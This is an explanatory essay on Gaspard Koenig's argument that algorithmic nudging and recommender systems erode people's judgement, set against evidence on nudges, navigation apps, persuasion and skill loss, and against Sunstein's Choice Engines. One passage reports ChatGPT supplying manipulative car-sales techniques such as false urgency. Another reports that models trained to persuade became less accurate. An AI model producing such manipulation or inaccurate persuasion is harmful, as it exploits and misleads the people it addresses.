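# Gaspard Koenig on algorithmic nudging, free will and the erosion of choice

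## Who is Gaspard Koenig, and why did a liberal philosopher take up AI?

Gaspard Koenig (born 1982) is a French philosopher, novelist and essayist who argues that the main danger of artificial intelligence (AI) is its convenience. As people let software pick their route, their film and eventually their job or their partner, they practise their own judgement less. Koenig set out this argument in *La fin de l'individu* (2019), "The End of the Individual", and has since defended it in columns and interviews. SKEMA Business School's *Conference of Gaspard Koenig* (2020), the notice for a talk in Paris, summarises his thesis that society should be cautious about AI because it will erode critical judgement, not because it will destroy humanity.

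Koenig came to the subject from politics. He studied philosophy at the École normale supérieure lettres et sciences humaines in Lyon, wrote speeches for Christine Lagarde when she was France's finance minister, and worked in London for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. In 2013 he founded GenerationLibre, a classical liberal think tank, and by the time of the interview *Gaspard Koenig* (2016) he was also a columnist for the business daily Les Echos and the Financial Times. He is a liberal in the European sense. His founder's statement for GenerationLibre describes liberalism as the chance for each person to live their own life and choose their own values, and insists that this freedom can't be split into political, social and economic parts. The philosopher Monique Canto-Sperber has since become the think tank's president, according to its *Governance* page. Koenig has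 also tried to join liberalism with ecology, an attempt that Lepeltier (2026), in *Gaspard Kœnig ou la trahison du libéralisme*, attacked as a path to a poorer and less free society.

### The vocabulary of the argument

Koenig borrows several terms from behavioural economics, which studies how people actually choose rather than how a perfectly rational person would. The most famous is the nudge, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts what people choose, without forbidding anything or changing costs much. A canteen that moves the fruit to eye level and the cake to a lower shelf is nudging its customers. Thaler and Sunstein call the setting in which people make a choice its choice architecture, which includes the order of the options and the default,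 the option that applies if a person does nothing. A canteen has to put the cake somewhere, so it always has some kind of choice architecture.

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging as libertarian paternalism, the view that institutions may steer people towards what is good for them if every option stays open. Putting the cake on a low shelf is paternalistic because the canteen manager is acting on a view about what customers ought to eat, and libertarian because they can still take the cake.

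A recommender system is software that predicts what a person will click, watch, buy or follow, and ranks options accordingly. Two subscribers who open a film streaming service at the same moment see different films at the top of the home page because the software has made different predictions about them. Engineers build the algorithm to raise a particular quantity, called its objective, such as viewing time or average travel speed. Vie publique's *IA avec ou contre nous* (2021), a French official publication, lists the places where people already depend on such software: search engines, social networks, navigation, flights, housing, jobs and sometimes the search for a partner. It counts nudge theory among the developments that justify a fear of diminished free will. Nudge theory is relevant to recommender systems because they are choice architectures that change with each user and each visit.

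The last term, utilitarianism, comes from moral philosophy and is the doctrine that the right choice is the one with the greatest total or average welfare across everyone affected. Koenig explained his objection to it in *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*, an interview with the sociologist Ivan Napreenko published by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog in October 2023. In his example, five people stand on the fifth rung of a ladder, and four of them can climb to the seventh if one goes down to the third. The average height would rise from 5 to 6.2, so a utilitarian would approve of the move and dismiss any complaint from the person on the third rung. Koenig believes that AI systems generally work this way, serving the group at the expense of some of its members.

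That is a large generalisation. Viewing time is a measure of a company's success, and a service can raise it without making anybody better off, which no utilitarian would applaud. In *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l‘individu*, an admiring review for the University of Trier, von Ungern-Sternberg (2021) also asks whether Koenig's quarrel is with utilitarianism rather than with AI. The reviewer concedes that many applications of AI rest on utilitarian thinking, but argues that AI can also be used without it, by a dictator or, the reviewer hopes, by a free person.

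### The journey and the book

Koenig wrote *La fin de l'individu* as a travel report. Over several months he travelled west around the world, from Cambridge and Oxford to Boston, New York, Washington, San Francisco and Los Angeles, then to Shanghai, Beijing, Tel Aviv and Copenhagen, and home to Paris. He met 125 specialists: researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, professors, legislators and artists. Enjalbert (2019), who reviewed the book for Philosophie Magazine, names the mathematician Cédric Villani, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb among them. The 400-page French edition appeared in September 2019, followed by a German translation in 2021 and a Russian one in 2023.

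One person who declined was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Californian AI theorist. Koenig opens the German edition, *Das Ende des Individuums*, with Yudkowsky's reply, "Sorry, I can't help you", which he presents as a sign of the gulf between the people who write algorithms and the people who live with them. The refusal also mattered because Yudkowsky is one of the best-known proponents of the fear that Koenig goes on to dismiss as a myth, and would have made a strong case for it.

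The book has six chapters. In the first two, Koenig tries to demystify AI and argues against the idea of a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human. The third, on what he calls the turnstile principle, makes the core argument. Koenig writes that psychology, economics and neuroscience have gradually weakened the idea of free will and left a picture of people as creatures whom others can and should nudge for the good of the whole. The turnstile stands for how gradually this happens, as people pass through one turnstile after another, each time giving up a choice in return for some comfort.

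In the fourth chapter, Koenig borrows his method from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s and described how democracy was changing its institutions and habits. Koenig does the same for AI and lists the losses: art without artists, science without causes, an economy without a market, law without anybody to blame, and so on, ending with theology without God. In the fifth, he compares China, which embraces the technology however much freedom it loses, with a Europe so attached to freedom that it is killing off its own technology, and places the United States between them. In the sixth, he proposes remedies, including a property right in personal data.

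Koenig's interviews are good evidence of what people in the industry believed in 2018 and 2019, but poor evidence of how recommender systems affect their users, since hardly any of the 125 interviewees were there to speak as ordinary users. Koenig does not claim that they are a representative sample. He admits that he often arrived in a city with half his diary empty and filled it through the people he met.

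### Harari's prediction

A question in *Homo Deus*, a bestseller by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, prompted Koenig's travels. Harari argues that the sciences have already done away with free will in theory, and that a flood of extremely useful devices and systems will now do so in practice by leaving no room for individual free will. He asks whether democracy, the free market and human rights can survive this, and concludes that they cannot.

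The prediction is persuasive because these systems are useful, so nobody has to impose them. *Vive l'arbitre libre*, a review in the French doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, recalls Harari's own example. He says AI would have helped him find out sooner that he was gay and spared him much torment. A person who refused such help in the name of free will would give up a great deal.

For a liberal this is worse than an ordinary threat to liberty, because it threatens the idea of an autonomous individual who decides freely and answers for what they do. Koenig defends this idea, and he thinks Western societies have more or less rested on it since the Enlightenment. It justifies individual rights, markets, the vote and criminal punishment. Koenig asks why a person would still need a vote, or should accept any criminal responsibility, if an algorithm can predict them better than they can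 predict themselves and proposes better decisions than they would have made. Liberals also trust the market because the customer is supposed to know best, and that trust has a weak foundation if an algorithm produces the customer's wishes.

Nudges and recommendations pose a difficulty for liberals, who traditionally hold that you acted freely if nobody forced you. Nudges and recommendations always pass this test, so Koenig suggests that an act may be voluntary, in that nobody compelled it, and still not be free. This is a considerable concession for a defender of markets. He compares it with the one liberals had to make after the crash of 1929, when they gave up pure laissez-faire and accepted that the state must regulate. Now, he says, they must question the primacy of individual rationality. Otherwise they will have no answer when he asks how Google differs from the Chinese Communist Party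 if both use the same nudges towards the same utilitarian ends.

Koenig arguably makes liberalism depend more on free will than it needs to. Elections are a peaceful way to remove bad rulers, and would remain so even if voters were entirely predictable. But they do need voters whose opinions the rulers have not manufactured, so the worry still holds on that narrower point. Koenig does not accept Harari's conclusion either, and answers it by defining freedom more modestly, as a person's own deliberation.

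### The fears that Koenig rejects

Koenig is dismissive of most other warnings about AI. In 2023 Elon Musk and thousands of others signed a petition for a moratorium on its development, citing the survival of civilisation. Koenig replied in a column for Les Echos that they had fallen for an old science-fiction fantasy. He relies on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who traces human thought to the body and to homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps itself in balance. Koenig argues that people can give things meaning and make decisions because they have living bodies. In his view, a superintelligence would have no purposes of its own and so could not want anything, good or evil.

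This reply is not convincing. A system can cause harm without wanting to if its objective is badly chosen. Koenig should agree, since his own case against recommender systems is about software that wants nothing and still steers people where they would not have gone. He also told Napreenko that few AI experts had signed the petition and that most signatories were astrophysicists, philosophers and sociologists. Yet his column names two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among the signatories, who also included Harari.

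Koenig thinks the only jobs that will disappear are those that people had already made mechanical. He points to chess, which is more popular than ever even though computers have long played it better than any human. The book adds an observation from Siddharth Suri, a Microsoft researcher who studied the online workers who label images and do other small tasks for AI systems. Suri found that as soon as engineers automate one task, another turns up that needs people. Neither point is strong evidence about the future of jobs. People watch chess for the players, while few customers care who processed their invoice. A steady supply of small tasks is also a poor substitute for a profession when the pay, by the book's figure, averages about two dollars an hour.

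Koenig opposes a moratorium but supports regulation. He ends the same column by calling on governments to step in quickly, because he thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT endanger the very idea of truth by producing plausible statements that nobody can trace to a source. When he had asked ChatGPT for philosophical remarks on compost, it supplied a fine quotation from Rousseau's *Emile* that he could not find in the book. He has also proposed banning social networks for children under 16.

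All of this rests on Koenig's view, which he set out in 2019, that AI reproduces the results of human thought but not the process. A child who has seen one cat can recognise the next, whereas the software of the time needed huge numbers of pictures that people had labelled. When newspapers reported in 2018 that an AI had beaten fifteen leading Chinese doctors at diagnosing brain tumours, he replied that thousands of doctors had labelled the images, and that it was no miracle if together they did better than fifteen colleagues. In 2023 he was still saying that machines find correlations but do not reason.

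This account of what AI can do is out of date. As of late 2026, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Doan (2026), in *Et l'IA créa*, disputes the related view that AI is merely frozen knowledge, citing new models' ability to solve mathematical puzzles and write poems. A solution to a previously unsolved problem cannot be a copy of a human result. Koenig may still be right that the process differs from human thought, but we can no longer use that difference to predict which decisions people will be tempted to delegate. If anything, the temptation has grown, so his error about AI's abilities strengthens this part of his argument.

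### Is technology neutral?

Koenig also maintains that technology is neutral and that people simply use it. He told Napreenko that enthusiasts such as Musk and critics such as the French thinker Jacques Ellul both wrongly treat technology as the carrier of a political ideology. He cites David Graeber and David Wengrow's *The Dawn of Everything*, which reports that some communities settled down when the first farming tools appeared and others did not, so the tools did not dictate the way of life. He adds that societies have rejected human cloning, and that he uses AI on his phone to identify plants from their leaves without feeling pushed by it.

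Many would disagree with Koenig that AI itself is free of ideology. Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026) begin their discussion in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* with a remark by Melvin Kranzberg, whom they introduce as a sociologist, that technology is neither good nor bad, but is not neutral either. Napreenko raised a similar objection with Koenig, arguing that ideological decisions in the history of AI had predisposed it to certain uses. Koenig answered that the ideology lies in particular commercial uses, not in the technology.

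His own examples make that position hard to defend. In the same interview, he complained about a film projector that only worked with Netflix, Google Play and YouTube, had a button for each on the remote control, and required him to sign in to Gmail. The choice architecture was built into the device, so the buyer could not use the projector without it. He also agreed with the investor Peter Thiel that AI is "communist", which seems inconsistent with calling it a neutral tool. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the same techniques allow different designs and people can choose between them, and this is all Koenig needs. If engineers chose the objective of a recommender system, they could have chosen another, or left the choice to the user.

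## How do algorithms take over everyday choices, and does the evidence agree?

In the third chapter of *La fin de l'individu*, Koenig gives a six-step argument for how people could lose the habit of deciding for themselves without anyone taking decisions away from them.

1. People choose badly. Psychologists and economists have found that people misjudge risks, put off saving and stay with whatever option is already in place. Neuroscientists trace decisions to processes in the brain of which the person is unaware. Koenig thinks this research has gradually undermined the idea of free will.
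2. Behavioural economists offer nudges as the remedy. If people's mistakes are predictable, somebody who knows about them can arrange the options so that people make fewer of them.
3. AI personalises nudges and spreads them to every decision. A canteen has one layout for all its customers, but software can try a suggestion on one person, record the response and adjust the next suggestion. Koenig describes this technique, reinforcement learning, as rewarding the machine for good results, and mentions recommendations of books and films as a typical use.
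4. People comply because it is comfortable. Accepting a suggestion saves effort and usually turns out well, so they accept the next one too. In a passage that Enjalbert quotes, Koenig describes them as dazed by comfort and efficiency.
5. Their acts are then voluntary but perhaps not free, because the software shaped the wish as well as offering a way to satisfy it.
6. Responsibility in markets, voting and criminal law loses its basis, because the choice may have begun in somebody else's software.

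The argument starts badly, because evidence of bias does not refute free will. Calling a choice biased means that the person missed a better reason that was available, which only makes sense for someone who can respond to reasons. Evidence of bias also doesn't show that someone else should steer people's choices. *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy* (Fritzen, 2023), a master's thesis at Central European University, lists a standard objection to nudging, that it is unclear how the person who designs a nudge can know what is good for the person who receives it. Fritzen finds AI nudges more worrying than ordinary ones because the software has a great deal of personal data and people are so used to it that they no longer notice it.

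Koenig's conclusion about responsibility is most striking in criminal law. He notes that the US Supreme Court has treated free will as a condition of the whole legal system. He also expects automated enforcement to make respect for the law unnecessary, as von Ungern-Sternberg explains in her review. A car that can't exceed the speed limit, for example, gives its driver no choice about obeying it. But people who follow recommendations can still be guilty of an offence. A driver who follows the satnav the wrong way down a one-way street still has to pay the fine. Courts excuse people who acted under threat or could not understand what they were doing, and a recommendation neither threatens people nor stops them from understanding their actions.

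Officials who rely on algorithms are a harder case. *Autorité des machines* (Constantinidis, 2025) discusses the Dutch welfare scandal, in which an algorithm that scored people's fraud risk reproduced an institutional prejudice against people of foreign origin or on low incomes. Constantinidis cites Dominique Grégoire, the data protection officer at Forem, Wallonia's public employment service, who asks whether the person who has to decide is really entirely free to do so. Whatever one's theory of free will, it is a serious problem that the official remains answerable for the decision but may lack the time or information to disagree with the score.

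### The ladder and the road

Koenig also claims, in his interview with Napreenko, that AI offers him the choice that is best for him and the rest of society together, not the one that is best for him alone. In his ladder example, five people start on rung 5. Four climb to rung 7 and one drops to rung 3, so the average rises to 6.2. A careful utilitarian would measure welfare instead of rungs, and might reject the change if the drop hurt one person more than the climb benefited the other four. But Koenig is bothered that nobody in this calculation has a right to stay on rung 5.

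Koenig's objection is much stronger when the same person loses every time. Suppose instead that the five take turns going down, repeating the move five times and starting from rung 5 each time. Each person spends four rounds on rung 7 and one on rung 3, so everyone averages 6.2, which is better than staying on rung 5.

Koenig's everyday example is satellite navigation. He says a GPS route improves traffic overall but is not necessarily the best one for the driver. L'Humanité (2023) uses a hypothetical case to show how these aims can conflict. A thousand vehicles an hour travel from A to B, either by a narrow street or by another road. The other road always takes an hour. The narrow street takes an hour if everybody uses it, but half an hour if only 500 vehicles do. Every driver picks the narrow street because it is never slower, so everybody takes an hour. If the police force half of them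 onto the other road, those drivers still take an hour, but the rest take 30 minutes, and the average falls to 45 minutes.

This is less harsh than the ladder, since nobody is worse off than before. The diverted drivers can still complain, because any one of them could save almost half an hour by returning to the narrow street. Similarly, traffic in New York flowed more freely on Earth Day in 1990, when the city closed 42nd Street, one of the busiest in Manhattan, though people had expected jams.

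However, navigation apps did not work in the way Koenig described. Arora and Kreidieh, both engineers at Google Research, write in *The power of collaboration* (2026) that all the top navigation products route vehicles individually and that system-wide optimisation does not yet exist. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) reports simulations of three cities in which a varying share of vehicles followed the apps' recommendations and the rest took their own routes. When many vehicles followed the apps, traffic, congestion and emissions were concentrated on fewer roads. Another version of the study, *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, reports that the apps did reduce carbon dioxide emissions when the roads were almost empty. At busy times, then, the apps seem to crowd drivers onto the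 same streets instead of spreading them out as a utilitarian planner would.

Google has since tested something closer to what Koenig had in mind. It selected roughly 100 congested road segments in each of 10 large American cities. Over six months, it alternated between days with the normal version of Google Maps and days when the app favored other routes with similar travel times. The change altered the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Typical speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. Across all affected segments, speeds rose by about 0.35%.

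So an algorithm can serve the group, and drivers seem to sacrifice little on average. But if a commuter's usual road is on the list, the app diverts them every morning, which puts them in the same position as the person who always goes down the ladder.

### Three kinds of steering

Koenig applies one argument to state nudges, commercial recommenders and systems that optimise for all their users, but these three have less in common than he suggests.

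A law that puts employees into a pension scheme unless they opt out is a state nudge. The officials behind it appeal to research on bias and mean to help the chooser, as Koenig says, and the default works because doing nothing is comfortable. But officials usually give everybody the same default, with little personalisation, and a pension scheme covers only one of the many decisions in a person's life. Hédoin (2012), reviewing a book by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, sums up its thesis as an equation in which utilitarianism plus behavioural economics equals paternalism. Saint-Paul fears that economists are giving the state a scientific excuse for increasingly intrusive policies. Yet his examples include bans on alcohol and tobacco and compulsory pension saving, which remove options and so are not nudges.

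A commercial recommender fits the middle of Koenig's argument much better, because its suggestions are personalised, everywhere and easy to follow. The remedy is missing, though, because a company whose objective is viewing time or sales has no reason to correct a bias that keeps people watching, and may well profit from it. In *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), written for France's national digital council, Alombert points out that private television channels already depended on capturing people's attention. She thinks the practice has never been as widespread as in the age of Netflix, whose main competitor is said to be sleep. The group does not benefit either. Koenig suspects that an act can be voluntary without being free, and this is most plausible here, because the company wants something different from what the user wants.

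A system that optimises for all its users, such as the modified Google Maps, does not rely on a theory of bias. Each driver who takes the narrow street is choosing sensibly, but together they cause a delay that none of them can fix by choosing more wisely. Koenig is right that such a system serves the group, and comfort probably explains why drivers obey it. But if they knew its objective and could easily refuse, they would have no grounds for saying that it had manipulated them. The freedom at stake is also modest, since letting an app choose the road to work does not make someone less responsible for how they vote.

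None of the three fits the whole argument. The state nudge is not personalised, the recommender is not designed for the user's benefit, and the traffic system does not involve people making biased choices.

### Is utilitarianism the real target?

This comparison strengthens von Ungern-Sternberg's objection that Koenig is arguing against utilitarianism rather than AI. Saint-Paul's equation doesn't involve a computer, and the police in L'Humanité's example can trade one driver's time against another's just by putting a barrier across the street.

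Koenig's own view that technology is neutral also supports this. If the tool is neutral, the fault must lie in the objective people give it, and a utilitarian objective is only one of many. He can't hold this view and also maintain that AI as such reasons like a utilitarian. He more or less conceded the point when he told Napreenko that the threat was not in AI as such.

But the objection applies to only half of Koenig's case. Imagine a recommender that serves a single user and always suggests what is best for them. Sunstein has proposed something close to this, an AI "Choice Engine", which Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* criticises because it would work. Nobody would suffer for the sake of the average, but the user would still get out of practice at deciding. Koenig's worry about judgement therefore doesn't depend on utilitarianism. He would have done better to argue it separately from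 his worry about the group, which doesn't depend on AI.

### How strongly do nudges work?

Koenig's argument depends on people following nudges, and researchers have measured many times whether they do. In their meta-analysis *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which means that the average person in the nudged group does more of the desired thing than about two thirds of people who weren't nudged. Changing the structure of the choice, for example by setting a default, worked better than providing information.

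That figure is probably much too high. Researchers are more likely to publish a nudge that worked than one that failed, so a meta-analysis of published studies exaggerates the effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with models that estimate how many disappointing results are missing. The average effect fell to 0.04, close to zero. The effects varied a great deal, though, so some nudges may still work well.

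DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided selective publication by obtaining the complete records of two American nudge units, teams that design and test nudges for government agencies. The records covered 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

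A gain of 1.4 points is useful to a government that sends out millions of letters, but it is far too small to suggest that officials can steer a population as they like. The trials are weaker evidence about AI, since most of the nudges were one-off messages and few adapted to the individual. They also measured what people did, not how well they judged, and somebody who pays a tax bill after a reminder has not lost any capacity to decide.

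### Recommenders, persuasion and lost skills

Recommender systems have larger effects. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, ran a field experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries. One group saw podcasts that were popular with people of similar age and background, while the other saw podcasts the software chose based on each user's own listening history. Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed by 29%. It also made each person's listening about 12% less diverse, but listening across all users about 6% more diverse.

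The experiment supports Koenig's claim that personalised suggestions change behaviour. It also supports a complaint in Le Quotidien du Médecin that algorithms remove the element of chance that people need to avoid repetition. But it counts against the idea that AI makes everybody alike, because users' listening became less alike. Both groups received recommendations, so the experiment compares two choice architectures and doesn't show what people would have chosen without either. Listeners may simply have found more of what they liked.

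Conversation gives software another way to influence people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either a human or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would move towards their opponent's position were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without them, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human.

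Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found much less reason to fear personalisation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, they tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, and personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Training a model to persuade and instructing it to pack its answers with information both had far larger effects. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

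Koenig is right about AI's influence, but he may be wrong that it depends on intimate knowledge of each person. Changing one's mind after hearing an argument is a normal use of judgement. It becomes a failure of judgement when the argument rests on falsehoods the listener cannot check, and the loss of accuracy makes this a real danger.

The best evidence of lost judgement comes from people who had an AI system and then had to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Koenig would predict this fall, but the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part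 of it. The study also measured only how often doctors found growths, which is a narrower skill than deciding how to live.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) provides firmer evidence because it reports a randomised experiment. Nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students practised mathematics, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Those given an ordinary version did 48% better in practice than students without a chatbot, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. They had apparently used it to get answers instead of learning the method. Another group's chatbot gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers. These students did 127% better in practice, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared.

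## What kind of freedom is at stake, and what do defenders of nudging reply?

Koenig warns that algorithms could take away free will, but they cannot do so if science has shown that it is an illusion, because nobody had it to begin with. Harari's prediction has the same problem, since he thinks free will has already gone in theory and will now go in practice.

Koenig replies by distinguishing *libre arbitre* from *arbitre libre*. *Libre arbitre*, the usual French term for free will, is the metaphysical power to have chosen otherwise even if everything in the world and in one's brain had been the same. *Arbitre libre*, which reverses the words, is a person's own deliberation, free of outside steering. Le Quotidien du Médecin uses *arbitre libre* for what people would lose in a society that relied comfortably on recommendations. The last chapter of Koenig's book has a section on the contrast,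 which the German edition translates as *Willensfreiheit* and *freier Wille*.

Suppose neuroscientists could trace every event in the brain that leads someone to rent a flat. One tenant visits five flats, compares the rents and commutes, and signs for the third. Another takes whatever the app lists first. Both decisions have causes, but only the first tenant's causes include weighing the options. Someone who thinks *libre arbitre* is an illusion can still see this difference and regret it if people stop choosing the way the first tenant does.

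Philosophers call this position compatibilism, the view that an act can have causes and still be free if its causes are of the right kind. David Hume defended a version of it in the eighteenth century. Koenig's distinction therefore doesn't refute the scientists Harari relies on, because he sets aside the metaphysical question. But he is entitled to do so, since courts hold people responsible without first establishing that their acts had no causes.

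Still, the distinction doesn't answer Harari's practical question of why anybody should go on deliberating once an algorithm makes better decisions. Koenig has shown that there is something to lose, but he still needs to explain why it is worth keeping.

### Mill on practice

Koenig writes in his introduction that if convenience triumphs, people will give up the freedom to choose, to rebel and to be mistaken, or what the English philosopher John Stuart Mill would have called the freedom to err. Mill defends something like it in chapter 4 of *On Liberty* (1859), where he argues that the mistakes people make against advice do less harm than letting others force their idea of the good on them. In his view, others may give someone reasons, and even press them on a person who doesn't want to hear them, but that person remains the final judge.

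On its own, this is a weak defence against an algorithm, because few drivers would mind losing the freedom to get lost when they use a satnav.

Mill makes a better argument in chapter 3 of *On Liberty*. He claims that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice. Someone who follows custom doesn't choose, and so gets no practice in recognising or wanting what is best. Like muscles, these powers are "improved only by being used". Someone who lets the world plan their life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, while someone who plans it themselves has to observe, foresee, decide and then stick to the decision.

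Mill concedes that somebody might guide such a person along a good path and keep them out of harm's way. But he replies that what people are like matters as well as what they do. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the imperfect people of his own day with them.

Koenig needs this argument because it applies even when the algorithm is right. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists interested in philosophy, explicitly connects the argument to AI in *Brave New Nudge*.

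Mill doesn't show, however, that the damage spreads from small choices to large ones. Exercising the legs does not strengthen the arms, and someone who stops finding their own way around town may still judge people well. The students and doctors in the studies of lost skills got worse at one particular task.

Mill is also an awkward ally for a critic of utilitarianism, because he was one of its most famous defenders. In *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (*Conversations with Tyler*, 2025), Sunstein calls Mill's liberalism a romanticised form of utilitarianism. Mill wrote that he appealed to utility in the largest sense, which included people's lasting interest in their own development, so a utilitarian of this kind could object to Koenig's ladder too.

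### Tocqueville on a mild power

Koenig takes from Tocqueville the method of following a single force through every institution. He claims to be Tocqueville's heir, although Le Quotidien du Médecin places him closer to Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, the journalist who wrote *The American Challenge*.

The other is an attitude. Koenig told Napreenko that Tocqueville recommends "a saving fear, which keeps one on the alert and fighting", rather than idle horror. Koenig does not want to ban AI, just as Tocqueville did not want to return from democracy to aristocracy.

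The passage about fear comes near the end of the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). One chapter earlier, Tocqueville describes what democratic peoples should fear. He imagines a crowd of equals, each absorbed in small pleasures, under an immense protective power that meets their needs, makes their pleasures easy and manages their main affairs. He asks whether it might spare them the trouble of thinking altogether. This power softens and bends people's wills but rarely forces them to act, and every day it makes the use of what Tocqueville himself calls *libre arbitre* less useful and rarer.

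In the interview, Koenig cites the saving fear, not this mild power. The Cosmos Institute applies the idea of mild power to AI, and complains that Sunstein discusses Mill but leaves out Tocqueville. Mild power very closely resembles Koenig's turnstiles, since in both cases people give up their judgement a little at a time without anyone attacking them.

The same chapter helps fill the gap in Mill's argument. Tocqueville suspects that people need freedom more in small matters than in great ones, because small matters come up every day and people who are directed in them get used to obeying. He also doubts that people who have lost the habit of directing themselves can choose their rulers well. On this view, a driver who always lets an app choose the route may gradually become a worse voter.

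That is a guess about how habits spread, and the studies of lost skills did not test it. Tocqueville was also thinking of a single government with uniform rules, which people cannot opt out of. Streaming services compete, treat each user differently and lose customers who cancel, so his warning applies more to software that a government requires people to use.

### Sunstein's Choice Engines

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, also starts from Mill but reaches the opposite conclusion. He reads Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as defending freedom of choice because people know their own tastes and circumstances better than any official does. But people often lack information and make predictable mistakes. Sunstein thinks an AI "Choice Engine" would respect their autonomy and dignity, because it could help with both problems and leave the decision to them.

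This reading of Mill is well supported. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), a study of when people interfere with other people's choices, also reads him as favouring liberty unless people know too little about the consequences of their actions. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the fall is only a risk, Mill would warn him and let him cross.

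In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) explains how a Choice Engine would work. People tell it something about themselves and what they want, and it recommends one or more options. A person buying a laptop might ask for one that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours on its battery.

His best argument is that ordinary nudges treat everyone alike and so often influence the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people who already control their eating than on those who struggle to. The same is true of graphic warnings on sugary drinks, which the average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see. A Choice Engine could help the people who struggle and leave the others alone.

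A Choice Engine could also correct present bias, the tendency to undervalue the future. Sunstein imagines a car that costs $800 more than its rival but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. He cites a study in which buyers paid only 16 to 39 cents more upfront to avoid a dollar of later fuel costs. The engine could rank cars as Good, Better and Best for a particular buyer, include climate damage if the buyer cares about it, and still show every other model.

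This is a serious challenge to Koenig. Nobody has to accept a worse option for the benefit of the group, every option remains available, and the buyer ends up with a car that suits them. If they would otherwise regret their choice every time they refuelled for ten years, it seems rather cold to refuse them help for the sake of their character.

Sunstein admits that the tool might rely on crude cues such as age and income, or have biases of its own. He also warns that self-interested companies could use it to exploit people's weaknesses. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it listed ten techniques, including false urgency and showing the customer even more expensive models first. He therefore wants legal safeguards. His definition also covers strongly paternalistic versions that forbid some options or make them very hard to reach. Those versions do not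 preserve freedom of choice, so Koenig has to answer the mild version.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

The Cosmos Institute replies that keeping every option open is not enough. It distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what one wants, from autonomy, the capacity to work out what to want. A woman who accepts the car the engine suggests may get a better one than she would have found herself. But if she never weighed comfort against cost, she got no practice at it. After ten years of this she can still opt out, but she may no longer be able to tell when she should. She would also be easy for a manipulative engine to exploit, because she would already be used to deferring to one.

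The essay also discusses who sets the standard for a Choice Engine, which is supposed to recommend what people would choose if they had adequate information and no biases. The people who build the engine will in effect decide whether a love of fast cars that use a lot of fuel is a bias or simply a preference. As buyers follow the engine's advice, their tastes may move towards those it attributed to them, which would make it look more accurate than it was.

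This worry is more serious because Sunstein himself acknowledges that economists disagree about whether car buyers neglect fuel costs, and that some studies find buyers pay close attention to them. If researchers can't settle the question for buyers in general, an engine has little basis for treating one buyer's taste as a mistake.

But the essay exaggerates when it treats every Choice Engine as a substitute for judgement. Someone who has to state what they want from a laptop has already done some of the thinking. Sunstein also imagines a "Tell Me Everything" version, which would leave much of the weighing to the user. The danger is greatest when the engine labels an option "Best For You" without showing the trade-offs and the user stops asking about them.

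*Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, makes the related complaint that his liberalism slides into positive liberty, with the state working out what is good for its citizens. Positive liberty means roughly that people are masters of themselves and pursue what is really good for them, while negative liberty means that nobody interferes with them.

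Koenig is open to the same complaint. He suggests that an act can be voluntary and still not free. This view also goes beyond non-interference, and it requires someone to decide which voluntary acts aren't free. He avoids paternalism as long as he only asks companies and governments to stop steering people, but he would become a paternalist himself if he overruled the choices of people whom software had steered.

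### AI that asks questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Koralus looks for a way for AI to help people without steering them. He accepts that people will need AI to cope with a growing number of complicated decisions, and that those who refuse it may become ineffective. But he fears that personalised nudging at this scale would amount to "autocomplete for life".

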